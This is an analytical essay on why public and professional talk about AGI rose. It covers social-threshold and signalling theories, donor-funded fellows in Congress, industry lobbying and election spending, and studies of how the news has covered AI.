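*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a simple mechanism that could explain why people who were interested in AGI stayed quiet, and why so many started talking at around the same time. A person's *threshold* is the share of the group that must act before that person will. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with one who will riot alone, one who will riot if one other person does, one who needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person needed two others instead of one, the crowd would be almost identical, but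 only the first person would riot.

In general, if a share *r* of the group has joined, the share at the next step is *F*(*r*), the proportion of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. The process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter warns against inferring individual attitudes from a crowd's behaviour. Newspapers would blame the full riot on radicals and the broken window on one troublemaker among solid citizens.

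Thresholds also depend on how much a person has to lose. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it. A doctoral student on the job market in 2012 probably needed many more colleagues to talk about AGI first than a tenured professor or a founder with private money did.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gives a reason why thresholds differ. He wanted to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everybody, including some of their leaders. In his model, people weigh the reputation they gain from a public position against the discomfort of misrepresenting what they think. When reputation matters more to them, they engage in *preference falsification*, publicly expressing a preference they don't privately hold.

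A simplified version with numbers shows how this produces thresholds. Suppose a researcher who speaks seriously about AGI loses 10 points of reputation if no colleague does so, and the loss shrinks steadily to zero as the share of colleagues who do rises to 100%. A researcher whose discomfort from hiding an interest in AGI is 3 points will speak once more than 70% of colleagues do. One whose discomfort is 8 points will speak once more than 20% do. Once enough of the researchers with greater discomfort have spoken, the others follow, without anyone having to change their mind about AGI.

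Kuran describes people who know what they want and conceal it. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a case in which people may not know what to think. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a writer and researcher who has warned about AGI since long before it was respectable. The essay draws on a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. People who are unsure try to look calm while checking how others react, and so mistake one another's calm for knowledge. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*.

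Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave the building, and that no event would do the same for AGI. Grace (2021) replied that people don't usually wait for a single alarm. In Grace's account, evidence builds up, discussion escalates, and a few brave people risk embarrassment early on.

The extinction statement of May 2023 was about as close to a fire alarm as anyone could arrange. It was published with its signatures attached, so no signatory had to go first, and readers learned all at once how many eminent people were willing to warn publicly that AI could cause extinction. But it also came after ChatGPT had been available for six months, which is more like the gradual process that Grace describes.

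If many people hid their interest in AGI until enough others were talking about it, talk of AGI rose faster than belief in it. ChatGPT would have changed some minds, but it would also have let people who were already interested say so. Kuran warns that once a revolution has exposed hidden conflicts, a writer with a little imagination can make it look inevitable under almost any social theory, and this warning also applies to explanations based on signalling.

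### Reports from people in the room

Since then, the professional risk seems to have reversed in some circles, though most of the evidence is a few people's firsthand accounts.

There is little documentary evidence for the common claim that people in San Francisco introduce themselves with their timelines. Jasmine Sun ends *agi (disambiguation)* with "Tell me your timelines!", but she is at least half joking. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore (2025) attributes the constant discussion of timelines to the wish to be right and the appeal of a game. She has a reason to find the subject a distraction, because she leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of frontier models whatever the date of AGI. Still, a timeline makes a good signal because it is short and invites the question "why that year?", which somebody who has only memorised a number will struggle to answer.

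Sun lists "Feel the AGI" and "What did Ilya see?" among the vague mantras that once put her off the whole subject. (Ilya is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.) Neither phrase makes a claim that anyone could check, but a person who has to ask who Ilya is reveals that they are an outsider. Sun also admits to being nervous about publishing the essay "because of how novice I feel". Spence's theory requires a signal to be harder for outsiders to send, and her nervousness is an example of that difficulty.

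"AGI-pilled" has become a compliment, at least among people who identify with the term. When Sun decided to take the subject seriously, she asked friends to introduce her to the "most AGI-pilled person you know". *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the specialist newsletter Transformer, reported approvingly on a "very AGI-pilled" congressional hearing, where lawmakers showed "situational awareness" that would have been unthinkable months before. *What Washington says about AGI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a language model to score members of Congress on how AGI-pilled they are, and includes a heading about who in Congress is "feeling the AGI". These examples show AI specialists expressing approval of this kind of talk, but not that members of Congress gain anything from that approval among colleagues or voters.

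Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, regards the evidence for AGI as flimsy. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), he reports that people who raise doubts about AGI in policy and legal discussions apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they aren't. He writes that this ritual "seems to buy credibility", and adds that using vocabulary from elsewhere marks a person as an outsider.

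Salvaggio's account is more careful than the thesis it supports. He says that attendees at AGI events don't necessarily regard a doubter as unserious, but if someone demands that the others acknowledge how implausible AGI is, they may dismiss the demand as unhelpful or political. He also describes a presenter who argued that AI was disrupting the market less than people had expected, then happily answered audience questions that assumed immense economic upheaval. The presenter may have been signalling or just being polite. Salvaggio doesn't say how many meetings he has in mind or who else was there, so readers can't tell how common the apologies are.

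### Audiences that mark it down

In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after people at Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. One senior Democrat who did not join them told Solender anonymously that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). The lawmaker is the ranking member of a committee, meaning its most senior member from the minority party.

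The same person supported a special committee on AI, partly because they thought it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning a lot about the subject when the committee could do it for them. An adviser in that office would gain nothing by being AGI-pilled and not much by being well informed about AI. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of jobs and not for others. Talk about AGI is a good example, because a forecast that gets someone invited back to a dinner in San Francisco could end a meeting on Capitol Hill.

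The request for anonymity may be routine, since members of Congress often make such requests. It may also mean that by September 2026 a Democrat preferred not to be seen dismissing the danger, which Kuran's theory would predict once alarm had become the popular position.

People who know both Washington and the technology industry describe a difference in culture that goes beyond AGI. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA and of the Pentagon's AI centre, told Axios that "both coasts think that they're in charge" (*What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, 2026). In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall teased the technologists who were descending on Washington in hoodies and sneakers. People at a start-up take those clothes as a sign that someone is too busy building things to dress up, but people at the Pentagon probably read them differently.

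### What a civil servant stands to gain or lose

Career officials have different incentives from politicians and think-tank staff. They rarely become famous for bold predictions, and they often have to advise on subjects they have just begun to study.

Officials' dependence on outside experts makes signals more important. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's signaling model to employers who can partly judge applicants for themselves, some better than others. Some able workers then skip the signal, and the better-informed employers hire them. An AI company can look at a candidate's code and needn't care when the candidate expects AGI. A deputy director with a week to find an adviser on AI has to rely much more on fluency, affiliations and recommendations.

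The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that rigid recruitment rules and the difficulty of firing career staff discourage US agencies from hiring. The institute is a partisan think tank that wants looser rules, but if it is right about the effect of the current ones, agencies will have fewer specialists of their own and rely more on outsiders. They may also adopt the outsiders' language. Salvaggio observes that people with the power to regulate have little time, so advisers rely on a shared shorthand, much of it developed by people who consider AGI inevitable.

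Job security could also have the opposite effect. Like Granovetter's tenured teacher, an official who is hard to fire risks less by saying something unfashionable, such as bringing up AGI before others do, or doubting it once most colleagues expect it.

Officials also have to consider how superiors will judge their mistakes. Suppose an official puts the probability of AGI within the planning period at *p*. Failing to prepare for a real change would bring the official blame *M*, and raising a false alarm would bring blame *F*. Recommending preparation is the safer choice if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, if *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If missing the change would be nine times as bad for the official as a false alarm, recommending preparation is safer at any probability above 10%. If a false alarm would be three times as bad as missing the change, the probability has to exceed 75%.

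Two officials who both put the chance of AGI at 30% could write opposite memos if one works in a department that punishes complacency and the other in one that punishes panic. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely may also sensibly recommend preparing for it, so government plans for AGI are poor evidence of what officials believe.

Short postings would strengthen whichever view of AGI is in fashion. If officials expect to have moved on before anyone can tell whether they were right, a successor will take the blame whether or not AGI arrives. *M* and *F* then both shrink, leaving only the reaction to the memo this month. An official who changes jobs every two or three years therefore has more reason than a permanent specialist to write what the current minister and the current experts find impressive.

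This argument is an inference from incentives, and there is little direct testimony to support it. Serving officials rarely write publicly about what helps a colleague's career, and accounts from Whitehall or Brussels of how raising or dismissing AGI affected someone's prospects are very hard to find. Mulchandani's and Beall's remarks concern the relationship between government and industry rather than promotion inside a ministry.

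### Sincerity, scepticism and costly acts

In *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe*, Stephen Diehl makes a much stronger claim than Salvaggio does, asserting that industry leaders who talk about AGI are insincere and that "most people know" it. *Kayfabe* is the professional wrestlers' term for presenting staged events as real. Diehl allows that some participants truly believe, and suggests that others show they know it is a performance by gently mocking the hype while still taking part. He offers no evidence about what any particular person privately thinks. Salvaggio, who is just as sceptical about AGI and has spent time with the people he criticises, concludes that they are well-meaning and not frauds.

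The signalling theory doesn't require insincerity. Spence points out that people who acquire an education need not think of themselves as signalling. A young policy analyst can read about AI for two years out of real worry, come to expect AGI soon, and find that this helps their career. The belief can also be true. In the example with costs of 4 and 14, listeners were right to treat AGI talk as a mark of knowledge. But they learned that the speaker followed the technology closely, not that AGI is near, because people who follow a technology closely can share the same mistake about it.

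Legg said on a podcast in 2022 that he had always put the chance of AGI by around 2030 at roughly 50%, and the presenter said Legg had been making such predictions for over 20 years. In that time the reaction went from eye-rolling to admiration, but his forecast hardly changed. Professional advantage therefore cannot explain why he adopted it, even if he later benefited greatly from it. It more plausibly explains why some people first adopted such forecasts in 2024.

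Doubting AGI can impress people as well. The scientist who messaged reporters about OpenAI was presumably displaying what he saw as good judgement. Sun complains that many critics of technology have stopped examining how AI might change society because they are afraid of "critihype", criticism that ends up repeating the industry's claims. If so, some critics are avoiding a subject because of how it would look to other critics. Diehl's essay, which draws on French philosophy and appeals to what most people know, lets readers enjoy not being fooled. Any test for signalling among people who expect AGI should apply equally to those who don't.

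Actions are usually better evidence of what people believe than talk, because they are harder to fake. According to Axios, AI companies can propose sweeping policies knowing that these are unlikely to be adopted, and still claim later that they warned Washington. Companies give up very little by issuing such warnings, so the warnings are weak evidence of what they believe. The researcher Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up equity to warn the public, which someone merely repeating fashionable opinions would be unlikely to do.

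Making a sacrifice for a belief is mainly evidence of sincerity. People have given up far more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be wrong, and the anonymous lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

### Better evidence

The evidence on AGI talk as a professional signal is almost all anecdotal. Sun and Salvaggio each describe their own circles, and the lawmaker is a single example. Nobody appears to have measured whether talking about AGI gets people hired, promoted or invited.

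A fairly inexpensive experiment could measure this signal. Researchers could ask congressional staff, career officials and think-tank recruiters to rate briefing notes that are identical except for one paragraph. That paragraph, assigned at random, would give a reasoned AGI timeline, a reasoned case against expecting AGI soon, or neither. If the thesis is right, the timeline should raise ratings of the writer's competence in some audiences and lower them in others. Some versions should also contain a technical error that a specialist would catch. If raters reward the timeline just as much when the writer has plainly misunderstood the technology, then talk about AGI no longer helps them tell which writers are informed.

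Finding out whether people hide their views requires a different method, the *list experiment*. Half the officials see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I doubt that AGI will arrive within ten years." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% of officials agree with the extra statement, and none of them has had to admit it individually. If only 40% express the same doubt when a named interviewer asks them directly, roughly a fifth of officials are concealing it. The method needs large samples because it is imprecise. With 2,000 officials, the margin of error on the 60% would be about nine percentage points, but Penta Group's survey of federal policymakers and staff already had slightly more respondents than that.

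## Funders, fellowships and staff moves

Since 2022 donors have paid to place technologists in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, and reporters in newsrooms. Companies and investors have spent much more on lobbyists and election advertising, often to prevent strict rules on AI. Grant records, tax filings and press investigations document a good deal of this activity, but they provide little evidence of whether anyone in government changed their mind about AGI.

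### A community that trains its own experts

Much of the donated money comes from people connected with *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Many members came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and some took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to work on making it safe.

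Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI at UCLA, and several colleagues examined the AI safety community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their work as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They call the community an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and ask how its members build and sustain it.

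According to the paper, four activities reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. A forecast that AGI is close could give the student a reason to change career, an adviser could suggest where to apply, a prize could pay for a first piece of research, and the forum could supply readers. After a few years, most of the people whose opinion the student values may share the same assumptions.

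In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed says the study began in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started putting large sums into the community. Some of the money went to outsiders, including computer science professors who accepted grants that freed them from a semester's teaching. Ahmed says they didn't look into the ideas behind the money.

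FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and its grant-making fund dissolved. Interest in artificial general intelligence still rose enormously in 2023, and the obvious reason is ChatGPT, which came out the same month as the bankruptcy. This is some evidence that funding alone doesn't explain the spread. It isn't a clean test, though, because Open Philanthropy kept giving and the people FTX had already funded were still around.

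The study mainly lacks a comparison with other fields. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore parallel communities in depth, though other professionals, such as cardiologists, also have prizes, career advisers and colleagues they trust. The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) announced a 2025 talk by Ahmed on the rise of an "epistemic monoculture" in AI safety. That term seems too strong for views on timelines, because people in the field disagree sharply about them. But critics aren't the only ones who worry about the field's isolation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions outside universities, safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

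### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's work on AI. His three main allies in that work, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

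Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would constrain companies immediately. Lazzaro described the programme as Silicon Valley's attempt to quietly influence the government from the inside.

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started as a project inside Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, replied to the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the project independently from the beginning, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Fellows receive about ten weeks of part-time training and talk to possible hosts until they find a match. They then work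 full time for a year or two on whatever they and the host agree. One of the first fellows helped run a federal programme that gave out free COVID tests.

Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, much less than AI companies pay, so they are unlikely to have applied for the money. Zwetsloot's safeguards should make it hard for a donor to tell a fellow what to write, but they have much less effect on who applies.

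Horizon has since grown. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for the 2027 intake, mentions a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on US tax filings, 11 grant-makers gave Horizon $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. About 39% came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, who also back Open Philanthropy. Another 47% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors, so the filings don't show who decided to give it.

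Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Even if each had worked for a different member, fewer than 3% of the 535 members of Congress would have had one.

That could still matter because expertise is scarce. In October 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office* (Irwin, 2026) found that no member of the House appeared to have anyone on their personal staff who worked only on AI. Congress also routinely borrows technologists. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 placements in 2026 by a separate programme, then on its sixteenth group.

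### Think tanks and newsrooms

The same few people have held roles at several of these institutions. Zwetsloot came to Horizon from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. The center's founder, Jason Matheny, went on to run RAND and sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board. RAND has also hosted Horizon fellows.

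According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. This is an unusually direct claim of influence, and it is better evidence than a record of a meeting because it links the work to particular decisions. But Matheny was a chief executive telling staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from providing a minor reference to writing a first draft.

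RAND sends its reports to peer reviewers and prints a standard notice that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. These measures help protect a researcher's conclusions, but not the choice of subject. Staff at its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI could be completely independent, and even sceptical, and still lead hundreds of officials through a day of planning for AGI. Some of those officials would probably conclude that serious institutions expect it.

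Funding journalists raises a similar problem. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporters who cover AI, including by placing them in newsrooms. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philanthropic money places fellows at major outlets, that some arrive with views from the AI safety community, and that they may be "laundering that ideology" through the press. She doesn't name Tarbell or cite a story that such a fellow slanted. The most important safeguards in any such scheme are that the newsroom's own editors decide what the reporter covers and that readers can find out who pays.

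Ahmed complained to Hendrix about disclosure, saying that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention that a project was related to effective altruism. Such advice makes influence harder to trace and makes innocent links look suspicious when somebody finds them. People had a stronger motive to keep quiet by September 2026, when Forlini reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A fellow who was open about such a link might have lost a job over it.

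### Lobbyists, executives and election money

Companies have much easier access to politicians than fellows do. In 2023 the Senate began its listening sessions on AI with the chief executives of technology firms. At one session, Hendrix recalls, Schumer went round the room asking people for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but an entry usually contains little more than a name, a date and a few words on the subject.

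Companies also hire people who already know politicians. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, worked in the Clinton White House, according to an opinion article on Common Dreams. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, was an aide to Hillary Clinton and later chief of staff to California's governor.

By 2024, IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. The campaign argued that AI was more of a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a press report that the campaign had already caused key lawmakers to tone down their more worried remarks. As with the claims about Horizon,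 the cause is uncertain. Lawmakers may have listened to the lobbyists, or they may have calmed down because a year had passed without a disaster.

Large-scale election spending came later. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. *The Influence Machine*, a Substack post that cites federal election filings, reports that an affiliated committee spent more than $4.4 million against Bores.

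| Money | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded grants to Horizon (Grantable) | $30.1 million | 2022–2024 |
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft on all subjects (Lazzaro) | Nearly $69 million | 2022 |
| Money raised by Leading the Future (Common Dreams) | $140 million | Before the November 2026 midterms |
| Spending against Bores by one affiliate (*The Influence Machine*) | Over $4.4 million | 2026 campaign |

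These sums paid for different things, so the largest did not necessarily have the most effect. The five companies lobby on many issues besides AI, and other sums paid for 30-second television adverts or for fellows who work in an office for a year.

The adverts against Bores attacked him for "enabling ICE", the immigration enforcement agency, because he had once worked at the data company Palantir. They had little to do with AI, and any message they carried about it was for other politicians. *The Influence Machine* reports, citing unnamed contacts in Washington, that members of Congress are being advised to avoid pro-safety positions. This account is third-hand, and politicians who took the advice would have changed their public statements but not necessarily their views.

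In May 2026 The Tech Oversight Project accused Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, of promoting industry arguments through undisclosed adverts by influencers on TikTok and Instagram. The accusation appeared in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network*. The group campaigns against the big technology companies, but its accusation rests on reporting by Taylor Lorenz in WIRED.

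The investors behind this spending mainly oppose regulation and the claim that AI could end humanity, not belief in AGI. Their warnings about China, if anything, make the technology seem more urgent. Brockman is president of a company whose stated mission is to build AGI. An official could hear from a safety group that AGI is near and dangerous, and from a company that it is near and profitable, without ever meeting anyone who is paid to argue that it is far away.

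The two camps also seem to share a donor. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is among the backers of the network that attacked Bores, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, which is probably his, among Horizon's supporters.

### One senator, one fellow and one bill

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, is an example of what the records leave out. During the fellowship, his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters raising concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Legislators then added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Many effective altruists support controls on chip exports, and Horizon's profiles of two other fellows mention work on such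 controls.

Nobody has established a link between the fellow and the bill, though this looks like a chain of influence from a donor in California to a bill in the Senate. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The fellow might have suggested the idea. Banks might equally have wanted such a bill already and picked a fellow who could help write it, or the fellow might have spent the year on something else. Dated drafts of the bill and a record of what Banks was saying about chips before the fellow arrived would help to settle this.

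Even if the fellow wrote the whole bill, it would not show that Banks expects AGI. A senator who did not believe AGI was possible could have introduced it for the same reason national security hawks support export controls, which is to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military.

The fellow's own views are also unknown. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Someone close to the organisation has reason to say this, but some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

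Persuasion also seems to require more than access to decision-makers. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists five factors that help expert communities influence policy: the issue is both uncertain and prominent, the experts have access to decision-makers, their goals fit existing institutions and respected data, they get involved early, and they are more credible and united than their rivals. Donors can buy a good deal of access, but it was ChatGPT that made AI prominent in 2023, and it did so for every office in Congress, whether or not the office had a fellow.

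### Choosing people who already agree

Funders may mostly be finding people who already share their expectations. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but a pool of applicants can lean one way without screening. Effective altruism's website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", so some applicants were probably worried about AI before they heard of Horizon. The matching process then adds a second round of selection, because an office already interested in a subject will tend to choose a fellow who knows about it.

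The evidence that Horizon influences its fellows concerns their careers. The charity adviser Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows for *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, and all of them said the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, so it had a reason to look for favourable evidence. Even if the fellowship did lead technologists into government, it may not have changed their views on AGI.

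Politicians also choose staff to suit their convictions. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make AI companies report dangerous capabilities, and in July he co-sponsored another that would require them to be able to shut their models down. By October he was advertising for an AI fellow, Irwin reported. Moran supported AI safety laws before he sought the fellow, but someone looking at his office in 2027 could easily conclude that the fellow had persuaded him.

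Comparing members of Congress who have hosted a fellow with those who have not can greatly overstate the fellows' influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of hosts and 20% of other members warn publicly about AGI, a gap of 40 points. If the figures were 50% and 15% before any fellows arrived, 35 points of that gap already existed. The share has since risen by 10 points among hosts and 5 among the others. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same number of points, the fellows account for 5 points of the gap.

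Even when funders only select people who already expect AGI, their money can spread that expectation through a government by changing who works there. Suppose two people in a policy unit of 20 expect AGI soon. If a donor pays for five more who also expect it, the share rises from 10% to 28% without anyone changing their mind. The unit now has more people to write memos about AGI, and a minister who asks around will hear about it more often. If colleagues then start to adopt the newcomers' view, the effect could be much larger than that of the hiring alone.

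Horizon could help separate selection from influence, since it presumably turns down some applicants who only just miss a place. Researchers could ask successful and narrowly unsuccessful applicants when they expect AGI, once when they apply and again two years later. They could do the same with offices that wanted a fellow but found no match. If the fellows' timelines shorten more than the unsuccessful applicants' do, the placement probably changed their minds. If both groups' timelines shift by the same amount, they were probably responding to something everyone could see, such as the models themselves.

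## News coverage and its effects on readers

Nearly all officials follow the news, while few have worked alongside a donor-funded fellow. Researchers have often counted the topics that news stories about AI cover and the people they quote, but have much less often run experiments on how these stories affect readers.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

In 2018 the British media mostly treated AI as a source of new products. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets for Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was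 nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

These figures show that companies strongly influenced AI news well before 2023. But much of what they promoted was phones and running shoes, which have little to do with AGI.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines how The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal covered AI shortly before ChatGPT came out. Three graduate students coded 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 in which AI was a central topic, recording 40 features of each. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The most common complaint, found in 53%, was that AI didn't work well enough. Five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Very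 few used the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", and those that did tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

The number of articles about AI in the three newspapers had fallen since 2019, then rose sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. By then DeepMind had been pursuing AGI for over a decade and OpenAI for more than six years, so if promotion alone could make these newspapers take AGI seriously, there had been plenty of time for that to happen. This timing favours the view that journalists were responding to what AI could do, although a product launch is also a form of promotion.

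Vicsek and colleagues also found that an article's tone varied greatly with its sources. When everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of articles were mainly positive, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were describing their own systems. The gap doesn't prove that sources swayed the reporters, because the choice of story affects both the tone and the sources. An article about a product launch will probably take a positive tone and quote the manufacturer, while an investigation into a biased algorithm may do neither.

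### How much of the news is about extinction?

The largest count suggests that existential risk takes up a small part of AI news. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that mentioned a harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort it into a category. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm, 50.6% covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% and environmental damage in 1.9%. (An article could fall into several categories.) Articles that mentioned existential risk made up less than 3% of all the AI articles collected.

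GPT-4o's average score against the human coders was 0.60, where 1 is perfect, although the researchers kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. They also couldn't retrieve most articles behind paywalls, which probably include a lot of what officials read. Still, existential risk was so far from being a leading topic that only a very large error would change that finding.

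In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories. One category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20% of the American articles, a figure that looks very different from the one in their first study. The category includes both human extinction and chatbots with weak safeguards, so it's a poor measure of how often newspapers discuss AGI.

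In this category, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that were unreliable or easy to break. The global study found the same tendency, with existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets were even more interested in the misuse of AI, which in their coverage included the government making it "woke".

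Neither study measures how many articles tell readers that AGI is coming. A story that predicts AGI by 2030 and mentions only its benefits wouldn't be in either sample.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises João Magalhães and Rik Smit's close reading of AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less straightforward hype than critics of the press had claimed. All three newspapers repeatedly conveyed "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that nobody can avoid AI's impact or predict its course. Watters's 2026 conference paper, *Expecting AGI*, examines how American national newspapers present AGI itself as urgent and inevitable.

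An official who has read no argument that AGI is possible could still conclude from such coverage that the government must prepare for it. This is close to van Lente's account of how a promise becomes a requirement.

Newspapers don't usually write about AI as if it had a mind, though doing so might also make AGI seem closer. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Language that attributed human-like thoughts to AI was present but not dominant, and it varied more between outlets than between regions.

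*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined who was quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. The other 33% came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called industry insiders "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

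This 67% and the 33% from Britain in 2018 don't show that the industry's share has doubled. The British figure is a share of articles, while Barakat's is a share of the people quoted in a single newspaper in a different country. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles. The figure also doesn't show what the people quoted said, and company staff have made some of the most alarming statements about AI as well as some of the most flattering.

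### The statements behind the stories

*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) is a close reading of 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology, including blog posts, interviews, manifestos and papers. Although it is not a study of news stories, it is sometimes useful for explaining news coverage. Most of the texts date from the year after ChatGPT's release and were written for a general audience. Thirteen are by enthusiasts such as Marc Andreessen, ten by "catastrophists" such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and five by critics of both camps, while three present several views.

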